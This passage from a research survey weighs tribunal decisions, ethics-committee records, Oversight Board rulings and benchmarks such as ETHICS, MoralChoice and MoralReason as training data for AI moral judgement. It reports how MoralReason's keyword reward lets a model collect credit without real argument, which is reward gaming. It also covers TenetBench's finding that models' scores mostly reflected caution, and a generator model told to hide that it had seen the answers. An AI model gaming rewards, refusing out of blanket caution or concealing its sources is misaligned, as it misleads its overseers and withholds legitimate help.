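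The whistleblowing cases give mixed evidence on whether the board is beholden to employers. It's hard to describe it that way when it tells a city engineer to defy her superior, report the city to the state and accept that she may be dismissed for it. But the board requires engineers to defy an employer only when the public is in danger. Otherwise it leaves the decision to management, as with the commercial product in Case 61-10, or to the engineer's conscience, as with the defence contract. In both whistleblowing opinions, the engineer also faces the consequences alone. The board twice warns that engineers may lose their jobs for speaking up and calls this a sobering fact, but it never considers whether engineers might protect one another. That omission is what one would expect if Stepback and Valle are right.

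The board's membership may partly explain this outlook. Of the seven members in 2019, four represented private practice, two education and one government. None represented engineers employed in industry, such as the man in Case 82-5. A developer who wanted to use the opinions without inheriting the board's outlook could add cases from bodies with a different membership, or keep the scenarios but have other people, including employed engineers, judge them. If their verdicts differed from the board's mainly in disputes with employers, that would be much stronger evidence for the criticism than a reading of the opinions.

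## Decisions of tribunals, ethics committees and the Oversight Board

The engineers' ethics board interprets a code and does not punish anyone, whereas a disciplinary tribunal can punish a professional, a research ethics committee can stop a medical trial, and Meta's Oversight Board can restore a deleted comment on Facebook. Hospital ethics consultants usually leave the decision to others, but they advise on the treatment of real patients.

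All four could supply training cases with realistic detail. But each considers only the cases brought to it, and only some of those become public. For a developer looking for training data, both kinds of selection matter at least as much as the quality of the reasoning.

### Disciplinary registers: rich in misconduct, poor in everything else

In Quebec, a professional *order* oversees a profession and disciplines its members. The engineers' order has a Disciplinary Council, an independent tribunal that hears complaints against engineers. Its decisions have been publicly available online since June 2001. *Canary in the Mine* (Mackenzie, Kesavan et al., 2025) collected 387 decisions issued between 2010 and 2024 and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify which articles of the engineers' Code of Ethics the offenders had broken.

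Gemini first summarised each decision, including the circumstances and the charges that ended in a guilty finding. It was then given one worked example and extracted those charges and the article numbers from its summary. A simple text-matching program collected the article numbers. The researchers counted each article once per decision, so that an engineer with twenty counts of the same offence would not distort the totals.

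They checked the results by hand on 77 decisions. Gemini had missed no articles, but only about 92% of those it listed were correct. Some of the false ones came from suspended proceedings, others from charges that the tribunal restated at sentencing. That accuracy is good enough for statistics, but about one in twelve training labels would be wrong, and each wrong label would attribute to an engineer a violation that the tribunal had not found. The check also tested only whether Gemini could read a verdict, which is much easier than reaching the same verdict from the facts.

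The 387 decisions contained 668 violations by this count. These five articles account for just over half:

| What the article covers | 2010–2014 | 2015–2019 | 2020–2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and honesty towards clients | 18 | 49 | 26 | 93 |
| Practices contrary to the profession's dignity or integrity | 7 | 55 | 11 | 73 |
| Honesty and transparency towards the public | 15 | 10 | 41 | 66 |
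| Misrepresenting facts | 11 | 11 | 38 | 60 |
| Independence and conflicts of interest | 9 | 39 | 6 | 54 |

(The paper's text calls the second of these the most frequently cited, but its own table puts honesty towards clients ahead.)

The totals reflect enforcement as much as engineers' conduct. Conflicts of interest rose from 9 to 39 and then fell to 6. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that this may be due to delayed enforcement, or to closer scrutiny after the Charbonneau Commission, a public inquiry into corruption in Quebec's construction industry. A model trained on the decisions from 2015 to 2019 would learn a very different pattern of misconduct from one trained on decisions from the next five years.

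The nurse who discovers a colleague's overdose shows why such a register contains so few examples of acceptable conduct. If she reports it, the colleague may go before a tribunal, and the file will describe what the colleague did wrong. Nobody will file a complaint against the nurse, so no tribunal will rule that she was right to speak up. If she keeps quiet and nobody finds out, there will be no file.

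Hard choices are missing for a related reason. A complaint succeeds when there is evidence to prove that somebody broke a rule. In the Quebec data, the most common violations are those that are easy to prove under clear rules, and Mackenzie and colleagues warn that the counts don't measure how serious each violation was. Including acquittals would help a little, but the study counted only guilty findings, and an acquittal may mean only that the proof was too weak. A model that answered "misconduct" every time would score 100% on a collection made only of guilty findings.

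One remedy is to pair each case of wrongdoing with a similar case in which nobody did wrong. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian collection tied to clauses of professional codes, has 279 pairs of tasks built from the same scenarios, in which one task conflicts with a code and the other doesn't. Fourteen models varied widely in how much more cautious they were with the conflicting task. On a scale where 0 means no difference, they ranged from 0.007 to 0.645, with a median of 0.111. *TenetBench* originally aimed to rank models by how well they follow professional codes, but withdrew that claim because the ranking mostly reflected caution. In about 70% of the pairs the conflicting task was also the longer one, so a model trained on them might learn to be more cautious with long questions.

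Disciplinary decisions do give reasons, but the reasons are often about the penalty. The Ordre des ingénieurs forestiers du Québec (2026), which regulates forest engineers, describes a case in which the engineer admitted several offences and both sides agreed on the sanctions, which avoided a contested hearing. The sanctions followed those for similar past offences. In another decision from the Ordre, the disciplinary committee describes its delicate task as choosing a sanction that reflects the legal principles and all the aggravating and mitigating circumstances. A model could learn from such decisions how serious one kind of misconduct is compared with another, but it would learn less about where misconduct begins.

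Unlike the engineers' ethics board, these tribunals usually name the person. OACIQ's *Disciplinary decisions*, the public list for Quebec's real estate brokers, gives brokers' full names beside decisions in French. One entry is an order forbidding disclosure of the personal and financial information in the evidence. The Ordre des ingénieurs du Québec also posts court judgments against people who practise engineering illegally. According to its *Illegal practice and improper use of the title "engineer"*, it removes these notices after five years, or earlier on request if the person becomes an engineer. Developers can't remove a notice from a trained model in the same way, so they would do well to remove the names before training.

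A search limited to Quebec found no model trained on disciplinary rulings, and none tested on whether it could predict them.

### Research ethics committees: thousands of decisions behind closed doors

A research ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, reviews studies on people before they begin. It can approve a study, reject it or, most often, give a provisional opinion with a list of changes. Records of these decisions would be better training data than a disciplinary register, because they would include permissible conduct, forbidden conduct and the changes that make forbidden conduct permissible.

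Research ethics committees also make many decisions. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) describes 67 committees in England, each with up to 18 members, both experts and laypeople. Each committee meets once a month and considers about six studies. If they all keep to that pace, they produce roughly 4,800 reviews a year.

Very little of ethics committees' reasoning is available for training. Study protocols are confidential, and discussions usually stay in the committee's minutes. Published comments can be unhelpful too. *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports that some reviewers on Japan's certified boards write little more than "no issues". The study could not use public review results as an answer key because nobody had checked whether the reviews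 were correct. Even committees judging the same trial may not see one another's reasons. In a survey reported in *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India*, 82% of committee members and 76% of researchers thought a committee that approves a trial at one site should send extracts of its decision to the committees at the other sites.

Some studies never reach a committee. The English system covers only research in the National Health Service and adult social care, and research that particular laws bring under it. Researchers can also drop or redesign a study they expect a committee to refuse, so the worst ideas probably never appear in committee records.

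In *Mirror*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026) built an AI system for ethics review without such records. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 41,218 questions with reasoning and answers. Another AI model wrote the questions, just over half of them from books, a third from research papers, and about a tenth from regulations and guidelines. It also wrote the reasoning after seeing the answers, with instructions to hide that it had seen them. The training data therefore contains arguments for known answers rather than records of how committees reached their decisions.

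Training raised the model's score on research ethics questions from 65.4% to 76.1% when it answered directly, ahead of the much larger GPT-4.1 at 73.2%. When the trained model reasoned before answering, it scored only 69.3%, compared with 83.2% for the large reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This casts some doubt on the idea that the written reasoning taught the model to reason. The test questions came from the same pool as the training questions, so the scores are little evidence of how the model would handle unfamiliar problems.

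For more realistic tests, Ding and colleagues obtained 100 real research applications with identifying details removed, in which experts had marked the broken rules. For the hard cases that a full committee would debate, they asked senior ethicists to invent ten proposals, because no public records of committee deliberations were available. Fukataki and colleagues tested a more basic task, extracting information about a study from Japanese documents. GPT-4o extracted the study's design correctly in all ten trials and its aims and background in eight. They did not ask it to judge the study or compare its work with a committee's.

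The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises on disputes in academic publishing, makes anonymised cases public. *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing* used them to test Gemini and DeepSeek on arguments over authorship, and describes the cases as free from copyright restrictions.

### One protocol before twelve committees

A study normally goes to one committee, so the record doesn't show whether another committee would have agreed. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) tested this by sending an identical application to 12 British committees, whose members did not know about the experiment.

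Premature babies often need blood transfusions. Some doctors stop milk feeds during a transfusion because they fear a serious gut disease, while others think stopping is more dangerous. The trial would assign babies at random to one practice or the other. Its most controversial feature was opt-out consent, in which staff would explain the trial to the parents and the baby would take part unless the parents refused. The researchers argued that parents give no consent to either practice in ordinary care.

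Nine committees questioned the opt-out arrangement. The researchers defended it in standardised replies so that every committee had the same information. Nine committees approved the trial, and three rejected it because they considered opt-out consent invalid. One of the three insisted that parents sign something whether or not they opted out. A committee that approved the trial accepted a clear note in the baby's records instead.

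Trace and Kolstoe analysed the minutes of these meetings alongside two exercises run by the Health Research Authority, which oversees the English committees. In those exercises the committees knew they were taking part in a comparison and could not question the researchers. One application proposed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections, and the other a study of "safer sleep boxes" for babies who sleep beside their parents.

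To measure how far the committees noticed the same things, Trace and Kolstoe sorted their comments into themes. They called a theme a "top theme" if more than half of the committees raised it, and gave each committee the score

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{top themes it raised}}{\text{all themes it raised}}.$$

The table adds the probability that two committees picked at random gave the same opinion, calculated from the published counts.

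| Study | Committees | Opinions | Two committees agree | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding during transfusions | 12 | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 59% | 0.32 |
| Chinese herbal medicine | 15 | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 49% | 0.23 |
| Safer sleep boxes | 20 | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 61% | 0.35 |

Two committees deciding by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. Real committees would probably agree more often on routine applications, since the transfusion trial included features chosen to test them and the herbal medicine study was contentious. They might also have been less divided over the two other studies if the researchers had been able to answer questions. Trace and Kolstoe note that earlier studies found committees fairly consistent in their final opinions but much less consistent in their reasons.

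The measure behind the low scores for reasons is harsh, because it would mark down a committee for being the only one to spot a real danger. The 15 committees that considered herbal medicine raised 130 themes between them, many of them small points about the information sheet. Across all the exercises, only one committee devoted more than half of its themes to matters that most of the others had also raised.

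Trace and Kolstoe also could not find clear reasons in the minutes for why similar discussions ended in different opinions. A model trained on the minutes might learn to produce a convincing list of concerns without learning which concern should stop a study. The transfusion trial is more useful because the correspondence shows exactly what the committees disagreed about. Gale and colleagues published the correspondence with the minutes, so these are among the few committee records that a developer could read.

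Ethics committees can reach different decisions even when they follow the same national guidance. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* describes a study of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that needed approval across Europe. In three countries, some hospitals got permission and others didn't. This happened in Italy and Israel despite national guidance, because local committees interpreted the guidance differently.

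### Hospital ethics consultations

Many hospitals let doctors, patients and families call in an ethics consultant or a small team when they are unsure or disagree about what would be right. These cases involve the kind of hard choice that disciplinary registers lack, but they may have no verdict. Under the *facilitation* approach, consultants help the people involved reach their own decision, and a recommendation is optional. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) examined more than ten years of consultations at one German university hospital because little was known about when and why consultants make recommendations.

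Some ethicists think that a recommendation imposes the consultant's values on the patient. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* argues that recommending a course of action differs from ordering it, but favours the word "advice". It also acknowledges that ethics, unlike medicine, has no scientific evidence that could prove one recommendation better than another. A collection of only those consultations that produced a recommendation would be easier to train on, but would leave out cases where the consultant thought it best not to give one.

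*Comparison of ethical judgments exhibited by clients and ethics consultants in Japan* (Nagao, Kadooka and Asai, 2014) examines the requests and responses from every case that consultants reviewed across Japan between October 2006 and October 2011, only 60 in total. Paired documents like these would make good training cases, with the request as the scenario and the response as the verdict and rationale. But they contain details of illness and family life that could identify a patient even without a name, and outsiders can normally read only the researchers' analysis.

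Somebody also has to ask for a consultation. If the whole ward agrees on a bad decision, or a junior nurse has doubts but doesn't dare to raise them, the consultant never hears about the case.

There is almost no evidence on how often ethics consultants agree. Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, gave one case of a patient with Alzheimer's disease to four experts, a physician and an ethicist from each of the United States and Japan, and interviewed them. All four wanted to establish a consensus, and consultants from both countries took a facilitating approach, but their assessments and recommendations differed. This shows that experts sometimes disagree, but four people are too few to show how often. A search found no other study that gave several consultants the same patient.

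*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) examined the values of 12 leading models through similar clinical decisions about invented patients. AI models wrote the cases, and physicians reviewed each one in two blinded stages before it entered the collection. In a survey, physicians also chose between two recommendations for each patient. Inventing the cases protects real patients, and offering two options forces a verdict every time, but this method leaves out the conversation with the family, in which a consultant may discover that the disagreement was about something else.

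### The Oversight Board: one comment, several standards

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions about what users may post. Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work* reports that the board began work in 2020 with academics, journalists and civil society figures among its members. The board chooses its cases from users' appeals. Meta must follow its rulings on individual posts but need not follow its recommendations about the rules.

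The Oversight Board publishes far more than most research ethics committees do. Its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists in-depth "standard" decisions, rapid "expedited" decisions for emergencies, and short "summary" decisions for cases in which Meta reverses its decision after the Board selects them. The summaries are useful because they add easy cases. In one from 2026, Meta had removed an educational video about the anatomy of the vulva and then restored it with a warning screen. Case numbers for that year had reached at least 51. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (Oversight Board, 2026) announces a review of a different kind of penalty, Meta's decision to disable an entire Instagram account.

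The Oversight Board's standard decisions record reasons and disagreements in detail. *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) concerns a fabricated video in which an unnamed Scottish councillor appears to welcome refugees "even if they rape our women". Meta had left it up. The majority ordered its removal as hate speech because it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. A minority thought that the video targeted the councillor's supposed opinions and that political speech deserved more protection. If the video had not been hate speech, the majority would have favoured a "High Risk" label, one minority a milder label, and another minority removal. A training example that kept only the verdict "remove" would omit most of this reasoning and disagreement.

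The same case shows how much the selection of cases depends on chance. Two people reported the video and then appealed, but no human at Meta looked at it. It reached the Board only because one of them, who was not the councillor, appealed again. A harmful post never becomes a case if its victim gives up after the first automatic reply, nor does a wrongly deleted post if its author doesn't appeal.

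Review bodies can apply at least three standards: the law, a professional or company code, and ethics. These often overlap. The Quebec engineers' code, for example, is a legal regulation, and most of what it forbids is also wrong. But Mackenzie and colleagues point out that a project can meet every safety standard and still neglect its effect on the environment. Asking whether a project complies may therefore give a different answer from asking whether it is right.

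An early Oversight Board decision shows the difference between the standards. In January 2021 a Facebook user in Russia posted about the protests in support of Alexei Navalny, the imprisoned opposition leader. Another user criticised the protests, and a Navalny supporter called this critic a "cowardly bot". Meta's *Case on a comment related to the January 2021 protests in Russia* explains that the company removes content meant to degrade or shame private individuals, in some instances only if the target complains. The critic did complain, and Meta took the comment down.

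The Oversight Board (2021) agreed that the removal followed Facebook's rule on bullying and harassment. It overturned the removal anyway, because the rule restricted free expression more than the standards in international human rights law allow. The removal also conflicted with Facebook's stated values, including "Voice", which the Board considered particularly important in a country that routinely suppresses free expression.

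The Board judged Facebook's removal of the comment, not whether it was wrong to call a stranger a coward. Someone can think the comment unkind and still want it left up. A developer who turned the decision into a training case would therefore have to state the question precisely, because the answer to "Did the comment break the rule?" is yes, while the answer to "Should Facebook have removed it?" is no. If a program paired the comment only with the word "overturned", a model could learn that the insult was fine.

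The answer about the rule may also become outdated, because the Board uses its cases to press Meta for changes. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 recommendations that Meta had responded to by December 2025, though a response does not always mean that Meta made a change. Each case would therefore need to include its date and the wording of the rule at the time. A search of research preprints found no AI system trained or tested on the Board's decisions, so nobody seems to have had to solve these problems yet.

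## Short hypotheticals written to order: ETHICS and MoralChoice

Researchers who invent their own scenarios aren't limited, as tribunals and review bodies are, to problems that somebody brings to them. They can commission a thousand scenarios about broken promises, each with a nearly identical version in which nobody breaks a promise, and pay people to label them all. Paid workers wrote most of ETHICS this way, and language models wrote most of MoralChoice, a smaller collection of two-option dilemmas. Both began as tests and have since supplied training data.

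### Building ETHICS

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, wanted to know whether language models could predict moral judgements that most people share. Their collection has over 130,000 examples in five parts:

| Part | Examples | What the model judges | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 26,547 | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | "I usually greet my neighbour, but not today, because she has red hair": unreasonable |
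| Virtue ethics | 38,000 | Whether a character trait fits the scenario | "She got too much change from the clerk and instantly returned it": honest |
| Deontology (duties) | 25,296 | Whether an excuse or a supposed duty is reasonable | Asked to walk a dog: "But the dog was walked 30 minutes ago": reasonable |
| Utilitarianism (well-being) | 22,818 pairs | Which of two situations is more pleasant | Learning that one has cancer on a birthday is more pleasant than learning it on a wedding day |
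| Commonsense morality | 21,759 | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | "I broke into a building": wrong |

(The justice item is an invented illustration of the format. The counts combine the training and test portions.)

The writers were mostly workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They came from the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and had to pass a qualification test. About half of the commonsense part consists of longer stories from Reddit, with verdicts based on users' votes.

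Other workers then labelled the crowdworkers' examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those on which too few agreed. At least four of five workers had to agree on justice, deontology and short commonsense items, and all three had to agree on a character trait. The researchers also avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing. The high agreement in ETHICS therefore results from the filtering and is weak evidence of how often people agree on ethics. Workers in India later relabelled the short commonsense test items, with ten workers per item, and the majority label matched the existing one 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches.

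A model can do well on such data for bad reasons. If most sentences containing "stole" are labelled "wrong", it can rely on that word and ignore the rest of the story. To prevent this, the workers wrote many examples in pairs with similar wording and different labels. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards the elevator. He holds the door with his foot in one version and presses the button to close it in the other, so a model can't tell the two apart by the word "elevator". Only Eric's action changes, which is an advantage over found cases. The engineers' two whistleblowing opinions differed in so many ways that a model could have concluded that women must report hazards.

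The researchers also filtered the test items. They trained two small models on 80% of the examples, tested them on the other 20%, and repeated this five times with different splits. Items that were easy for both models probably contained giveaways, so only the hardest items went into a "Hard Test". The researchers did not apply this filter to the training portion, so a model trained on it can still learn the giveaways.

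### What the first models made of it

The best of the original models, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0% on the normal test and 47.9% on the hard one after fine-tuning on the training portion. GPT-3, which was given only some examples in its prompt, averaged 39.3% and 32.3%. In three of the five parts, a model got credit only if it answered a whole group of related items correctly. Random guessing averaged 24.2% across all five parts.

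The models made some absurd judgements. RoBERTa-large, trained to score how pleasant a situation is, scored winning $100,000 at 15.2 and winning $101,000 at 14.9. It also rated the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. BERT-base put the probability that a piece of eugenic advice was clearly wrong at 55% when the woman receiving it was called Lauren, and at 46% when she was called Ruth.

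Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether models trained on these clear-cut cases were less confident about unclear ones, using about 1,000 Reddit posts on which users had split roughly evenly. The three models scored between 56% and 69%, where 50% is guessing, so the training evidently did little to teach them which cases are unclear. ALBERT-xxlarge, the best model on ETHICS overall, scored lowest.

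All of these figures are out of date. By mid-2023, most models already chose the sensible option in MoralChoice's clear-cut scenarios, which are about as difficult as the short commonsense items in ETHICS. A current model's high score on ETHICS would also be hard to interpret, because the test has been public for six years and may be in the model's training text.

### Ethics or etiquette?

Clausen and colleagues object that ETHICS claims to represent theories from moral philosophy but relies on anonymous crowdworkers for the crucial step of turning those theories into examples. They also think the published examples look more like common sense, personal preference and social etiquette than moral judgement.

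The items largely support this. One depends on whether a dog needs a second walk within half an hour, which is mostly a factual question about dogs, and another involves holding an elevator, which is a matter of good manners. The justice part has a normative heading but uses a descriptive standard, since a reason counted as "reasonable" if workers could easily imagine an ordinary person giving it.

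The utilitarian part has a more basic problem, which is that a model could rank every pair of situations correctly without having learned utilitarianism. Workers ranked situations by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. Utilitarianism is about everyone's combined well-being, and its hard cases are those in which one person's gain is another's loss. The ranking task never requires a model to weigh the two. *JETHICS*, which copies the five-part design in Japanese, describes its own version more modestly as a check on whether a model can judge human well-being.

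The stated aim of ETHICS is a partial answer to this criticism. Hendrycks and colleagues meant it "to measure, but not load, ethical knowledge", and deliberately left out dilemmas. A model that answers that teachers should let students cheat is not ready for questions about the end of life, and easy items are a sensible way to detect this. They also warned that the collection was too small to instil ethical knowledge soundly. This justifies using easy items, but it doesn't explain why an item about dog-walking should be named after a theory of duty.

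The name "deontology" matters when other researchers rely on it. *Where Paths Split* asks models, for each deontology item, whether an action is acceptable "from a deontological perspective", and uses the labels to find the parts of a model that represent deontology. If Clausen and colleagues are right, some of those parts may only help the model judge excuses. The method did push models towards the chosen theory on everyday dilemmas, but its main measures are based on which theory's name the model produces, and a model can use the word "deontological" without reasoning from duties. Many later datasets also contain ETHICS items, so the same doubt applies to them.

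### MoralChoice: ten rules and two options

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, based their MoralChoice scenarios on ten rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert thought underlie everyday morality. Five forbid harm: killing, causing pain, disabling, and depriving someone of freedom or pleasure. The other five protect trust by forbidding people to deceive, cheat, break promises or break the law, and by requiring them to do their duty. Each scenario offers two actions, at least one of which breaks a rule.

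| | Clear-cut scenarios | Ambiguous scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Final number | 687 | 680 |
| How they were written | GPT-4 received the description of a rule and wrote 25 scenarios at a time | The researchers wrote 100, and an older OpenAI model wrote more in the same style |
| Number before selection | 1,142 | 2,000 |
| Who decided how clear they were | Three paid annotators, by majority | The researchers |
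| Average length of the description | 15 words | 36 words |
| Example | A driver can wait for a pedestrian or hit them | A dying mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life |

Sources disagree about the total number of scenarios. The two sets add up to 1,367, the total given in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses the scenarios to measure how similarly two AI agents decide. Scherrer and colleagues twice give the total as 1,767, and An and Du repeat it. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the original paper gives the set sizes as 687 and 680 everywhere else.

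Annotators also marked which of Gert's rules each action breaks. All three agreed 83% of the time on the clear-cut scenarios and 70% of the time on the ambiguous ones. These tags are more informative than a verdict alone because they identify the considerations at stake, but they don't show which one should win. The 680 ambiguous scenarios have no recorded verdicts, so a developer must get verdicts before training on them.

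Letting a model write the scenarios was quick, but the quality suffered. In one clear-cut item, a surgeon can either follow the guidelines and save the patient or "make a critical mistake during the operation". Nobody chooses to make a mistake, so the item can't test a moral choice. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios lack variety and that they did nothing to ensure a range of professions or settings.

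Scherrer and colleagues put the scenarios to 28 models, each in six wordings. Most models preferred the sensible action in the clear-cut cases, with some exceptions in sport and games. At least seven models, for example, strongly favoured faking a foul in basketball to win a free throw. In the ambiguous cases most models had no clear preference, but seven did. Four of those seven (GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Google's PaLM 2) also agreed strongly with one another. The researchers suspect that the companies' training on human preferences gave these models leanings that carried over to dilemmas the training didn't cover. If so, a model may already favour one answer to a dilemma that philosophers still debate, and new training examples would have to compete with that preference.

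### Borrowed dilemmas

Researchers can reuse scenarios that psychologists and philosophers wrote for people. The Defining Issues Test, for example, presents six dilemmas and follows each with 12 statements that bring out the reasons behind a person's judgement. Researchers use the answers to place the person at a stage of moral development. Other studies use the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenes based on the theory that morality grows from innate concerns such as care and loyalty.

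Unlike ETHICS, such material has wording that psychologists have tested, and it often comes with answers from large, carefully chosen samples of people. But Clausen and colleagues doubt that it transfers well to language models, because most of these instruments rest on theories about human minds. A score that places a teenager between two stages of development, for example, has no obvious meaning for a model. They also find that AI researchers mostly use outdated versions of the instruments. For training, the instruments are too short, since the six dilemmas that are enough to assess a person are far too few to teach a model.

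Trolley problems, in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer, are easier to produce in large numbers. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 studies of moral competence in language models. Seventeen used simple cases of this kind, and one of the 69 had over 97,000 variants of the trolley problem, all about whom to let the vehicle hit.

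Another drawback of well-known hypotheticals is that a model may only be repeating a familiar answer. MoralChoice's ambiguous scenarios are less famous, but they have been online since 2023, so a model may have seen them too. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* uses them to test how far added context changes a model's choices.

For the study, GPT-4o rewrote 302 of the dilemmas in up to three ways each, keeping the two actions the same. One version spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third, relational version replaced strangers with family or friends. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader. The relational version makes the hostages "your family".

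In the original wording, 19 of 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule, and newer models from most companies leaned further that way than older ones. The rewrites made nearly all the models more likely to favour breaking it, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios found shifts of a similar size. People shifted most when family was involved (12 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8 points), whereas spelling out the benefits shifted the models most on average.

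A 36-word dilemma leaves out who the hostages are, so each judge has to fill the gap or ignore it. Two judges who disagree may be picturing different hostages. Their verdicts are also unreliable precedents for a real case, in which the hostages are always particular people.

### MoralReason: rewarding a theory

An and Du's MoralReason, a reinforcement learning experiment, starts from the 680 ambiguous dilemmas. Scherrer and colleagues judged the ambiguity themselves and asked annotators only which rules each action broke. An and Du wrongly describe the dilemmas as ones where human annotators disagreed about the better action.

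The verdicts came from Claude Sonnet 4, which chose an action in each dilemma under utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics in turn. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. Claude chose to kill him under utilitarianism but not under the other two theories. Such disagreements were uncommon, and An and Du had 171 dilemmas left after removing those on which all three theories agreed. They used 119 for training and 50 for testing, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for each theory.

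Every answer earned a reward with two components. If $k$ is the number of words in the answer that appear on a list associated with the theory, the reward was

$$R = R_{\text{choice}} + \min(0.3\,k,\ 2),$$

where $R_{\text{choice}}$ is +3 for the action that Claude had chosen under that theory, −1 for the other action and −3 for an answer with no clear choice. A plain answer with the right action scores 3. The wrong action wrapped in seven approved words scores 1, and the right action with the same words scores 5. An and Du set the cap so that vocabulary could never outweigh the choice, and it can't. But the model still earns up to 2 points for using the words, whether or not they form an argument. This is a cruder check than a rubric, and it is open to the same trick of collecting credit for content that isn't there.

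On the 50 unseen dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue score began at 0.586 and never improved. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, so the training had little to add.

The scores look like accuracies but are not. An and Du first calculate $s_f$, the share of the actions favoured by theory $f$ that the model chose, and then convert the three shares into numbers that add up to 1:

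$$\tilde{s}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{g} e^{s_g/\tau}}.$$

The formula stretches differences more when the constant $\tau$ is smaller. With $\tau = 0.1$, for example, the trained model's scores of 0.964 for utilitarianism and 0.014 for deontology would correspond to a gap of only 42 percentage points between the underlying shares. An and Du also report each model's best score on the test dilemmas at any point in training, which makes the results look better. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

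Training did carry over to the unseen dilemmas, but it may have taught something simpler than a moral theory. In most MoralChoice dilemmas the first action keeps a rule and the second breaks it. Claude's utilitarian chose the second action 41% of the time, compared with 25% for the deontologist. That difference must come from dilemmas on which the theories disagree, so if these percentages hold for the full collection, always choosing the second action would match the utilitarian verdict in at least six out of ten disputed cases. A model that had only learned to break rules, or to pick option B if the options kept their order, would therefore appear to be learning utilitarian judgement. New dilemmas in which the utilitarian choice is to keep the rule would help to distinguish that judgement from these shortcuts.

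### The facts arrive already sorted

The case of the nurse who discovers that a colleague gave a patient an overdose could easily be written as a MoralChoice scenario: "You are a nurse. Your colleague gave a patient a double dose and asks you to keep quiet." Action 1 would be to report it, and Action 2 would be to say nothing. A reader sees immediately that there is a moral problem, who is involved and what the options are.

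On a real ward, a nurse might see a chart entry that doesn't match the prescription while also dealing with eleven other patients, a broken printer and a colleague who seems tired. The hard part may be noticing that anything is wrong. The writer of a short hypothetical has already noticed the problem for the reader, so a model trained on thousands of hypotheticals only practises judging problems that have already been identified.

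Snoswell and colleagues regard this as the most serious weakness in how researchers test models' moral competence. They call the missing skill *moral sensitivity*, the ability to pick out which facts matter morally. To see how common the problem is, they searched for studies from 2020 to 2025 and followed citations in both directions until they found no new ones. They kept 69 studies and classified each by its scenarios, the behaviour it tested and how it scored that behaviour.

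Of these studies, 37 used artificial dilemmas, 24 used staged everyday scenes, and only 14 used cases from real sources. Snoswell and colleagues judged that all but one study gave the model scenarios in which the important features already stood out. In the exception, models played text-based games and had to sort through the game's descriptions. Only three studies tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging. Fifty-two studies compared models' answers with a reference verdict, while 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

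Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then grading it on the last 1%, though the percentages are rhetorical. Their review tallies how researchers designed their tests, so it shows that almost nobody has measured moral sensitivity in realistic conditions, not that models lack it. It also doesn't compare models trained on short hypotheticals with models trained on messier material. Still, a test or training set that doesn't require moral sensitivity can't reward it.

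Longer cases only partly solve the problem. The engineers' ethics board also condenses a dispute into a page of facts, and its members know they are looking at an ethics case. But its page on the city engineer includes irrelevant details that a 15-word scenario has no room for, such as the canning season and the vegetable waste, so a reader has to work out that the water supply is what matters.

Snoswell and colleagues would rather give models the full raw records of what an AI agent saw and did, not just the moment when something goes wrong. They also want collections of good moral reasoning under several theories, which could train a second model to recognise and reward sound arguments. An easier option would be to add irrelevant detail to existing hypotheticals, for instance by placing the double dose in a full night of charts. Some of those nights should contain no error, or the model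 will learn to expect one every time.

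## Philosophers' scenarios and marking schemes: GenEth and MoReBench

Crowdworkers supplied most of the verdicts in ETHICS, and Claude supplied those in MoralReason. Two other projects used people trained in ethics. GenEth, a program from 2014, takes ethicists' verdicts on a handful of dilemmas and works out a rule that fits them. For *MoReBench*, philosophers wrote marking schemes rather than verdicts. Each scheme lists what a good answer to a dilemma should include, whichever option the answer recommends.

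### GenEth: a rule from six verdicts

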